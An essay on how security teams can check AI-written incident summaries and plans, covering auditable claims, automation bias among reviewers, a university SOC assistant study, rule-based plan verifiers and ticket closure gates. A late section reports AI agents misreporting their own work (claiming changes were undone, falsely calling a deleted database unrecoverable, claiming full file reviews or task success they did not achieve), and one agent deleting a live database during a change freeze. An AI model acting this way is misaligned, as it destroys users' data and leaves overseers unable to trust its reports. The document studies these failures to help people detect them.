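*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out rules for checking statements like "a person approves every external email", and the same reasoning applies to incident logs. Each claim needs a defined scope, a list of the records that would settle it, a note of who writes those records and a rule for deciding, all set before anyone looks at the evidence. The claim can then be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. One confirmed exception contradicts a claim about every case. Supporting such a claim requires complete coverage, which a log written by the party under investigation can't provide on its own.

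Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that also applies to VM-7. Suppose two nights leave exactly the same six records, L1 to L6. The storage query times out on both nights, but the intruder copies a customer file on only one. Any person or program that sees only these records has to give the same verdict for both nights, and "no data were accessed" would be false for one of them. The claim therefore can't be decided from L1 to L6, however capable the model that reads them.

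The team could check a narrower claim, that the storage-access logs contain no reads by VM-7 or its accounts between 01:52 and 02:21. If logging was on, and the team repeats the query successfully and finds no reads, this claim is supported. It still wouldn't cover data stored on VM-7 itself, or access from another machine with a stolen password. Someone would have to decide whether it answers the question a regulator or customer is asking.

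The claim about the configuration is easier to check. A change record could confirm that someone changed the setting, and a test could show whether the change closed the gap. A message from the owner would show only that the owner reported a fix.

### Rewriting the summary

Other professions that write reports for decision-makers have rules for separating evidence from opinion. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish source information from their own assumptions and judgements and to explain how gaps in knowledge affect their conclusions. In its *Requirements for Report Writing in Digital and Multimedia Forensics*, SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, likewise asks examiners to document the basis of any opinion they include.

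A VM-7 summary along these lines might open with "Probable intrusion on VM-7; access to stored data unknown", followed by this table.

| Status | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Root login from an outside address at 01:52 | L1 |
| Observed | New scheduled job at 01:55 | L2 |
| Observed | File download at 01:56 | L3 |
| Observed | Port scanning from 02:05 | L4 |
| Observed | VM-7 disabled at 02:21 | L5 |
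| Inferred | The login was probably an intrusion | L1 to L4, all within 13 minutes; wrong if an administrator was doing planned work |
| Inferred | The scheduled job may give the intruder a way back in | L2, three minutes after the login; wrong if the job's command is harmless |
| Unknown | Whether anyone read or copied stored data | L6 timed out; repeat the query |
| Unknown | What the downloaded file was, and whether it ran | L3 doesn't record this; examine the file |
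| Unknown | Whether anyone has fixed the configuration | No record; ask the owner and test the setting |

All five observed statements have support, and together they cover all five material records, so both scores are 1.0 for that part. The inferences don't fit the faithfulness formula. No single record contains the statement that the login was probably an intrusion, so a strict checker would count it as unsupported, and a model told to raise its score would remove it. But the reader needs this judgement to decide what to do, and ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. So it makes sense to score only the observed statements and have a person assess the inferences.

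The table is longer than the original four claims and would be excessive for a harmless phishing email, where one line for each status may be enough. The unknowns are worth keeping even in the short version, so the next responder knows what work is left.

A verdict also depends on the records available at the time. Rerunning the storage query successfully, for example, could change the verdict on a statement about data access from unknown to observed. The ticket should therefore list the date of each check and the records it used.

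### What software can check and what needs judgement

Simple software can check that each link leads to a record in the ticket, that the record's hash still matches, and that the times, addresses and account names in the statement occur in the record. It can also check whether a query finished and list the records that no statement links to. These checks take very little computing time and give the same result every time.

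These checks can't establish that a record means what the statement claims. Suppose a summary cited L3 for the statement that the intruder copied customer data at 01:56. The record exists, the hash matches and the time is right, but L3 records a file download. A person who opened the record would probably notice that it doesn't mention customer data.

Language models can also be used for this comparison, but their results vary widely. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic checkers to the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. On a set of 208 examples that people had labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The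 strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. A vendor's figure for unsupported claims therefore means little without the checker's name and error rates.

Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker anyway. The checker gives each claim a score for how likely it is that the record supports it. The team collects n claims that people have found to be unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

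k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of unsupported claims the team is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 such claims and α = 0.1, k is 90. The software then flags every new claim that scores no higher than the 90th claim on the list. A new unsupported claim has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, as long as it resembles the ones in the sample.

That condition is hard to meet, since a new type of attack or a new model may produce different errors. The method also doesn't limit how many supported claims it flags, so people may still have many claims to check. If 28% of claims are unsupported, as in the phone reports, people would have to check about 350 claims to collect a sample of 99 unsupported ones.

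Even with a good checker, people still have to decide which records are material, whether an administrator's planned work is a reasonable alternative explanation, and whether the logs are complete enough to support a claim of no access. Software can show the relevant records beside each statement, which leaves reviewers more time for these decisions.

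## What human reviewers should check, and why they miss errors

A ticket often records a review as just a name and a time. From this entry, no one can tell whether the reviewer opened the source records and compared the summary with them, or only read the summary and found it plausible.

A reviewer can read the four claims in the VM-7 summary in about 20 seconds, and nothing in them looks odd. Reading alone can catch a garbled sentence or a missing time, but the reviewer has to open the records to find that two of the claims are unsupported. A team therefore has to decide whether it is asking reviewers to approve the text or to validate it against the records.

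### Automation bias

Reviewers who mean to check a text may end up just approving it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have seen both kinds in aviation and monitoring work with older automation.

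The VM-7 summary could lead to errors of both commission and omission. A manager who tells customers that nobody accessed their data makes an error of commission. A technician who puts the machine back into service with the scheduled job still on it, because the summary doesn't mention the job, makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder for a reviewer to prevent because the summary has no sentence about the missing fact for her to check, so she needs a list of the records that no statement in the summary links to.

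The safety report's main example involving AI is a randomised experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

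People who had to type in a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures, as did people with a more favourable attitude to AI. The safety report cites both findings but omits that the group with the extra work was slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). That group also rejected fewer correct figures, so the extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. The change is still for the worse in incident response, where wrongly accepting a verdict of "harmless" usually does more damage than wrongly questioning it. Both groups scored only about ten points above the 57% a participant would have got by rejecting every figure.

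A SOC can easily create the same imbalance by accident. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new one, a tired analyst has a reason to approve. Marking a single claim as "unknown" should take no more effort than approving it.

The type of error affected detection much more than the extra typing did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. A wrong login time in a summary resembles the mistyped digit. A wrong claim that "no data were accessed" is closer to the errors involving definitions, because the reviewer has to know what a timed-out query does and doesn't establish. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, which suggests that telling reviewers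 to try harder won't help much either.

Beck and colleagues' participants were online workers checking figures they had no stake in. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did a task that matched their own work. Four found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it than studies of other participants. SOC analysts are also experts doing their own job, so Beck and colleagues' results may overstate automation bias among them. However, analysts see the same kinds of alert repeatedly, often under time pressure, and the effect of time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which it made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less.

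### An AI assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (September 2026), reports evidence from analysts doing their real work. Two doctoral students worked shifts as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant for triage while there. For the last four months, six of the SOC's more experienced analysts could use it on any ticket they chose. The assistant searched the logs, looked up addresses and devices, and drafted a closing report. The analyst then decided what to file.

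The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the filed reports for 108 tickets. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text in 98 of them (91%), its verdict in 72 (67%), and its recommendation in 74 (69%). They seldom edited heavily. They kept at least 95% of the draft in 59 tickets, and when they disliked a draft they tended to write their own report from scratch.

#### What made the drafts easy to check

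At first, the assistant reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. Before the change, analysts had used the assistant for only three tickets in more than four weeks. In the last four weeks of the study, they used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets, although other improvements and the analysts' growing experience may have contributed.

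A screenshot helps because ordinary software captured the page. The language model could produce only text, so it could invent a sentence about an address's reputation but not the screenshot. Analysts had always put such screenshots in their own reports for the same reason.

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. In the study's one clear case of a wrong verdict by the assistant, an alert included a link to a known malware sample only as background. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as though someone had found it on the computer. A screenshot of that lookup would be real but would prove nothing about the computer. A screenshot also can't show that the assistant failed to run a search it should have run. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the assistant ran the right searches, as well as whether the results are real.

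The draft's layout also mattered. The assistant followed the SOC's usual report format, so analysts knew where to look for each piece of evidence. Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to suit their own habits. When they did, they kept a median of 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The drafts may have been better, or they may just have sounded more like the analyst.

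Finally, all the assistant's tools were read-only. It could search logs and retrieve tickets, but it couldn't disable an account or close a case. If the assistant makes a mistake, the reviewer can discard the draft and has no changes to reverse, though read-only access doesn't make the draft easier to verify.

#### What reuse proves

The 91% figure shows that analysts accepted the text, but not that it was accurate. Measuring accuracy would have required a separate test, such as asking other analysts to reinvestigate some of the tickets without seeing the drafts. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody did this, and that the analysts weren't independent judges because they had already read the assistant's reasoning. The analysts also picked the tickets, perhaps choosing ones they expected the assistant to handle well.

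There is some evidence that analysts checked the assistant's work. They added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, so they had presumably opened at least one source themselves. In 12 tickets they filled in details, such as who owned a device, after the assistant's searches found nothing. One analyst caught an invented web address that fitted the pattern described in the alert but appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

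In 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Often the analyst probably knew something the assistant didn't. Fifteen of the tickets that the assistant called uncertain and analysts closed as harmless came from a single rule, which detects a service for making a computer reachable from the internet. Students on a university network often set up such connections. Knowing this is a reasonable basis for a verdict, but it isn't in the logs, so the analyst should add it to the report.

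The time savings are similarly uncertain. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated taking about 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated taking 8 without it for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Nobody timed the manual work. The recorded times also include interruptions, so the real savings could be larger. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the savings could also come from less checking.

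Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern about overtrust, since analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes. That seems a fair conclusion about a small group using an experimental tool at their own risk, but they note that people may behave differently once management has approved such a tool. By the end, one heavy user already said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

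### Why practitioners worry about over-reliance

For a study published in August 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Near the end, the interviewer asked participants to rate the impact and likelihood of five risks of language models: hallucination, bias, over-reliance, data leaks and declining performance over time. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, above hallucination, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

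A few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. They mentioned time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise, and feeling less accountable for a decision they share with a machine. One manager expected the habit of skipping reviews to form gradually. Because the tool works well, people would skip one review for convenience, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone having chosen to let it.

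The study measured opinions, so it can't establish how often any of this happens. Most participants came from Western Europe, all had used language models, and the researchers supplied the list of risks. The ranking is also a little artificial because, as one engineer pointed out, over-reliance would hardly matter if models never made mistakes. Still, the ranking suggests that a SOC should spend some of its budget on review, not all of it on a better model.

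### Which decisions need a person

A review checkpoint is a point at which work stops until a person has examined it. Too many checkpoints can be as bad as too few. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity warned a US government consultation about approval fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for confirmation begin to approve requests without looking. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. These companies sell AI agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the argument is sound. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers can also begin approving by reflex long before any failure reveals it.

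Government advice is similar. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a reviewer approves it.

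Waiting for approval also has risks. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about automatic containment. One analyst thought it was too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Each view is reasonable for some actions, and a SOC could divide the actions as follows.

| Action | When a person reviews it | Reason |
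|---|---|---|
| Searching a log | No approval needed | The search changes nothing |
| Locking one ordinary user's account | Soon afterwards | An administrator can unlock it |
| Switching off a critical server | Beforehand, unless damage is spreading | It stops a service and destroys evidence in memory |
| Deleting logs | Always beforehand | Nobody can reverse it |
| Closing an alert about an administrator's account as harmless | Before the ticket closes | Few people will look at it again |
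| Telling a customer that nobody accessed their data | Before the message goes out | The customer will act on it |

The VM-7 summary could do most of its damage through the last two actions, which are easy to leave off such a list because they don't change any computer system.

### Whether the reviewer decides first

Most tickets put the AI's summary above the logs, so the reviewer reads its conclusion before any evidence. A shopping experiment suggests that this order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews. The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, and by about 0.4 when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the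 summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

Choosing a dog leash is very different from investigating an intrusion, and the researchers deliberately made some summaries contradict the reviews. Still, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a remedy that is easy to try: having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. For VM-7, the ticket could first show the six records with the question "Did anyone access stored data?" This would restore some of the checking that analysts do when they write a summary themselves.

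The evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) agrees for single decisions. However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three techniques meant to make people think more carefully all failed to reduce the bias. People who don't enjoy thinking hard benefited least. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

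Deciding first also takes a lot of time, since the reviewer repeats part of the investigation, so it makes sense for a small number of serious tickets. Those tickets then contain both the reviewer's first answer and her final one, so a SOC can count how often a reviewer was right at first and switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this count as a standard way to measure automation bias.

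### Who may review

A reviewer has to know enough to recognise a mistake. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts can reliably find errors in a model's output, which is a problem because others saw language models as most useful to junior staff. The university SOC dealt with this by giving the assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience there. A SOC that can't do the same could have a senior colleague review juniors' AI-assisted tickets in serious cases.

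Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer should not benefit if the output is approved. Analysts do benefit when their managers count closed tickets, and the number of incidents handled is the most common SOC metric. A second person should review high-risk tickets, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on closing them. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described a similar "four-eyes" rule that two people must agree to a new response procedure. A second review adds little if the reviewer reads the same summary and opens none of the records. On a night shift with one analyst, requiring a second person may also leave the ticket open until morning.

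Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A team could avoid giving all its reviews to the colleague who is keenest on the tool.

Reviewers' skills can also fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it, though this is a single study from another profession. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks, but their position paper doesn't test these measures. A SOC could have each analyst investigate a few tickets a week by hand, which would also provide the measured times that the university study lacked.

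### What the reviewer opens and records

Teams often ask the AI to explain itself so that people can check its reasoning, but the results are disappointing. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. One person interviewed by Thurner and colleagues warned that a model's arguments can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

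A direct link to L6 passes the effort test because a reviewer can open it in seconds. The model's written argument that the data are safe fails the test, as does a note that the AI has reviewed its own work. Text inside logs can also mislead a model that reads them, so reviewers cannot rely on the model's account alone.

For a full check, the reviewer should open the records behind each statement that would change what someone does next, any searches that failed or returned nothing, and the records that no statement mentions. The ticket entry could look like this:

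| Field | Entry for VM-7 |
|---|---|
| Records opened | L1 to L6 |
| Statements confirmed | Login at 01:52; machine disabled at 02:21 |
| Statements changed | "No data were accessed" to "unknown", because the query in L6 timed out |
| Omissions added | Scheduled job, file download, port scan |
| Not checked | Whether anyone has fixed the configuration |
| Basis outside the logs | None |
| Reviewer and time | Name, time, and version of the summary |

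Software can fill in the list of opened records more reliably than a busy person can from memory, but the list shows only that a record was on the screen. The "not checked" field may be the most useful one, because without it later readers will tend to assume that the reviewer looked at everything. The "Basis outside the logs" field is for knowledge such as the university analysts' familiarity with what students do on their network.

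The time a reviewer spends on one item is a poor indicator of whether they noticed a problem. Beck and colleagues' participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds). Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. An analyst could, for instance, leave a review open while away from her desk. Planting known errors in drafts tests more directly whether reviewers notice problems.

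### The time review takes

Suppose an AI tool writes 200 summaries a day. At 30 seconds each, one analyst can read them all in 1 hour 40 minutes. Checking them against the logs at four minutes each takes 13 hours 20 minutes, so it needs at least two analysts for most of the day.

Four minutes is an assumption, and it is probably too low for complicated cases. Google's analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit an AI draft, and they were working from colleagues' notes rather than raw logs. Links to the right records would reduce the time, and a slow log search could easily double it.

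Few SOCs can spare 13 hours, so in practice the choice is usually between reading everything and checking some of it properly. If the team checks a share f of the 200 summaries against the logs and reads the rest, the total in minutes is

200 × (4f + 0.5(1 − f)) = 100 + 700f.

With four hours available, f is 0.2.

| Approach | Checked against logs | Only read | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 0 | 200 | 1 h 40 min |
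| Check a fifth, read the rest | 40 | 160 | 4 h |
| Check as many as possible, read no others | 60 | 0 | 4 h |
| Check everything | 200 | 0 | 13 h 20 min |

The third approach leaves 140 summaries that no reviewer has read. A 30-second reading of each can't establish that the summary is supported, but it still puts a reviewer's name on the ticket. If policy allows, it may be better to mark those 140 "not reviewed by a person", let software check their links and times, and spend the time on 20 more real checks. The quick reading is more worthwhile where summaries go straight to customers, who will notice a garbled sentence.

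The team then has to choose which tickets get the full check. Sorting by facts that ordinary software can read from the ticket is safer than sorting by the AI's verdict. The most damaging mistake is a real attack that the tool labelled harmless, and sorting by verdict would give those tickets only a light check. A ticket could automatically get a full check if it involves an administrator's account or a critical system, if any search failed or returned nothing, if the summary includes a claim that something didn't happen, or if someone outside the SOC will rely on it. VM-7 meets at least three of these conditions. If the conditions select 90 tickets a day and the team has time for 40, the team needs more reviewers or has to state and accept the risk of not fully checking the rest, because quietly shortening each check to two minutes would hide the problem.

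Busy days need a separate rule. With 300 summaries and the same four hours, reading each summary for 30 seconds takes 150 minutes and leaves time for only 25 full checks instead of 40. The team would then do fewer careful checks on the days when a large attack may be filling the queue. If reviewers skip the quick readings on those days, they have time for 60 full checks and can mark the other 240 tickets as unreviewed until someone can return to them.

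## Enforcing required steps and closing the ticket

A summary can match every record in the ticket even if the team skipped part of the response. Suppose an AI tool proposes keeping VM-7 disabled for now, restoring it from last week's backup, and then putting it back into service. Each step is sensible, but nobody has copied the disk, and the restore will overwrite the scheduled job and the downloaded file on it. After that, the team may never find out what the file was or whether it ran.

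A plan that omits a required step is easy to approve when nothing in it is wrong. A list of required steps helps the reviewer notice what is missing. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats an incident as over only when six conditions hold: the team has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder, closed the weakness and restored service. In the paper's example of a server infected with ransomware, the responders wipe the server only after they have disconnected it, checked the network for other infected machines and copied the whole disk.

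### A test on 200 real incidents

Software can enforce some of these steps by comparing a plan with written rules. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. For each incident, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 chose from five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, restoring a machine, resetting administrators' passwords and blocking an outside address. The models drafted plans for an analyst to review and couldn't carry out any action.

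Four rules applied to the plans. The first refers to a reverse shell, which is a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the machine.

| Rule | Requirement | Violations in 800 plans |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Isolate the machine if the logs show a reverse shell | 0 |
| R2 | Collect evidence before restoring a machine | 0 |
| R3 | Have approval for restoring a machine | 431 |
| R4 | Have approval for isolating a machine | 35 |

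Each model planned every incident twice, once with the rules written in its prompt and once without them.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Plans with an unapproved restore, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 173 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 104 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 89 |

Adding the rules made Claude's plans much worse and GPT-5.2's slightly better. Nearly all of the change for Claude came from plans to restore a machine. Two of the four rules mention restoring, which may have made the model more likely to include that step, but Barbieri and colleagues didn't test any explanation. Three reruns gave almost the same totals, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. A SOC that writes its policy into a prompt should therefore measure how the policy affects the model's plans, and measure again when the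 vendor changes the model.

### The rule-based verifier

The verifier is ordinary software with no language model in it. It takes the list of actions in a plan and makes three passes:

1. It adds any mandatory action that is missing.
2. It adds any missing prerequisite in front of the action that depends on it.
3. It removes any action that needs approval if the incident's data contain no approval.

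Each change goes into a log with the rule that required it. For example, if a plan only restores a machine, the verifier adds evidence collection and removes the restore, and the log shows one change under R2 and one under R3. Barbieri and colleagues considered using a second language model as a judge but preferred fixed rules because they always produce the same result for the same plan.

The verifier removed 466 actions and changed 56% of the plans. For Claude with the rules in its prompt, the share of recommended actions that analysts had also taken rose from 67% to 93%. No plan lost an action that the analysts had taken.

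#### What the violation rates measure

The verifier is very unlikely to have removed a step that analysts had taken. The analysts' task records contain no restores, so the models must have added all 431 restores that the verifier removed. The verifier also seems to have treated isolation as approved wherever an analyst had done it. Analysts isolated a machine in all but nine of the 200 incidents, and the verifier removed isolation from eight or nine plans in each of the four sets.

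The analysts' violation rate was zero, largely for the same reason. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they inferred approvals from the table that translates analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions. This meant every isolation by an analyst counted as approved. There were also no restores on record and no reverse shells in the logs, so the analysts couldn't have broken any of the four rules. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people seek approval more reliably than models.

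The 87% is also less alarming than it sounds because an analyst would read each plan before anyone acted on it, and could ask for approval then. "Restore the machine once the manager agrees" is good advice, but the verifier checked only a list of action names, where this looks the same as restoring at once. The paper also reports results for keeping the 466 actions in the plans and marking them as awaiting approval, instead of deleting them. This seems better for daily work because somebody will have to restore the machine eventually, and a deleted step is easy to forget.

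R2, the rule that would have protected VM-7's disk, was never triggered. The models recommended restoring a machine in 431 plans and, according to the paper, never placed that step before evidence collection. That is mildly reassuring, although evidence collection is harder to overlook when it is one of only five options. In a separate check with 14 actions and 18 possible rules, the verifier did add and reorder steps. This check shows that the software works, but it doesn't measure how often a model gets the order wrong.

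The step the models most often omitted was resetting administrators' passwords. Analysts did this in 191 incidents, but the models left it out of 515 of the 764 plans for those incidents (67%). An intruder who still has a working password can log in again. The analysts' resets may partly reflect a standard checklist, so not every omission was necessarily a mistake. Still, the verifier passed these plans because nobody had written a rule about passwords, and a SOC that relies on such software has to keep adding rules as it finds gaps.

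#### Stopping when no rule applies

Hammar and colleagues offer a partial answer for cases that the rules don't cover. Their system has a model propose three possible next actions and predict how many steps would remain after each one. If the predictions differ too much, the system recommends nothing and asks for feedback, for example from an expert or from a trial on a copy of the network. It measures agreement as

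λ = exp(−0.9 × V),

where V is the average squared difference between each prediction and their mean. If all three predictions are 4 steps, V is 0 and λ is 1. If they are 4, 4 and 5, V is about 0.22 and λ is 0.82. The system goes ahead only when λ is above 0.9, so a difference of one step in one prediction is enough to stop it.

On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 12 actions to recover, compared with 16 for the best of three larger models that worked without it. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the system received feedback on its rejected ideas and the other models didn't. When the researchers switched off the option to abstain, the share of actions that brought recovery no closer rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that option, three predictions from one model can agree and still be wrong.

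The planner keeps proposing actions until the model classifies the task as complete. This stopping rule is acceptable in a tool that advises a person, but it is a poor basis for closing a ticket.

### What counts as finished

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 covers the end of an incident in two items. Under RC.RP-05, the team verifies the integrity of restored systems, brings services back and confirms that they operate normally. Under RC.RP-06, it declares the end of recovery based on criteria and completes the documentation. NIST doesn't list the criteria, so each organisation has to write its own. The six conditions from Hammar and colleagues are a good start.

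Without written criteria, someone may mistake "contained" for "resolved" and close a ticket too early. VM-7, for example, has been off since 02:21 and no longer scans anything, but the scheduled job is presumably still on its disk. Some containment measures are also temporary. NIST's examples include an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours and another that may stay for two weeks. If the ticket closes on the first day, people may forget to remove them.

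Small changes of tense can make a planned fix look completed. The owner writes "I'll correct the configuration on Monday", a summary shortens this to "owner correcting configuration", and the closing note reads "configuration corrected". A failed query can end up reported as a clean result in the same way, as happened with L6.

Follow-up work gets lost because it often exists only as a comment in the ticket. Suppose an analyst writes "check the other machines for this job" at four in the morning and a colleague closes the ticket at nine. The comment is still there, but the ticket has left the queue. NIST recommends tracking such tasks, which a team can do only if each one has a name and a date.

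### AI agents that report unfinished work as done

People make all of these mistakes without AI. An agent that does the work and also writes the closing note adds another risk, because that note may be the only account of what it did.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case from September 2025 in which a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no differences, but the changes were still in the file. The account comes from the developer's bug report. Anyone can easily check this kind of claim by running the comparison themselves.

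A better-known case from July 2025 involved a false report about recovery. An agent from the coding service Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it and got his data back. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that he also complained of made-up data, made-up reports and false statements about a software test, which would be closer to a false report of completion. Those complaints rest on his own posts, but the successful rollback disproved the agent's statement about recovery. A responder who reads "the data cannot be recovered" in an AI-written ticket should have someone attempt the recovery.

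Single cases can't establish how common the problem is. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, and used each agent's tool-call record to check which files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed every distinctive line of at least one required file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a full review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%).

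Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The files fitted within every model's input limit, so lack of room wasn't the reason. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary tickets. But reading many files and reporting what they contain is close to what an agent does when it searches logs, so a closing note that the agent "reviewed all relevant logs" needs checking against the list of searches it ran.

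Developers often catch an agent's false reports because they use the result straight away. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. In episodes where the log shows a solution, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time. Usually nobody uses a closed ticket straight away, so a false report in it can last much longer.

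#### Why another model is a poor check

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in simulated customer-service work. In 616 of 1,730 failed tasks (36%), the agent reported success in its closing message. This happened in about 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The gap suggests that an independent check helps, but telecom was the only domain with one, so other differences could explain it.

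Language models did badly at spotting these false claims. Given one false success and one real one, the best of five model judges would rate the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the judges what the task required didn't help. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program trained on word patterns did better. If people could review a tenth of all runs and used the program to choose them, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, though half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The program also did much worse on a type of task it hadn't seen in training.

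For most closing conditions, a SOC can look up the answer, such as whether the account is disabled or whether the job still exists, instead of guessing from the wording.

### A closure gate

A closure gate is a set of conditions that software enforces before anyone can close a ticket. The gate below adapts the six conditions from Hammar and colleagues and adds two for failed searches and unfinished work.

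| Condition | Record that proves it | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack has stopped | Log of the isolation or shutdown | Incident lead |
| The team knows how far it spread | Finished searches for the same signs on other machines | SOC manager |
| The evidence is safe | Location and hash of each copy, made before any wipe or restore | Incident lead, before the restore; the ticket then records the loss |
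| The intruder has no way back in | Current list of jobs, accounts and files, read from the machine | SOC manager |
| Somebody has fixed the weakness | Change record, and a test made after the change | System owner, in writing and with an end date |
| Service is back to normal | Owner's confirmation and monitoring data | System owner |
| Every necessary search has finished | Query log with times and results | SOC manager |
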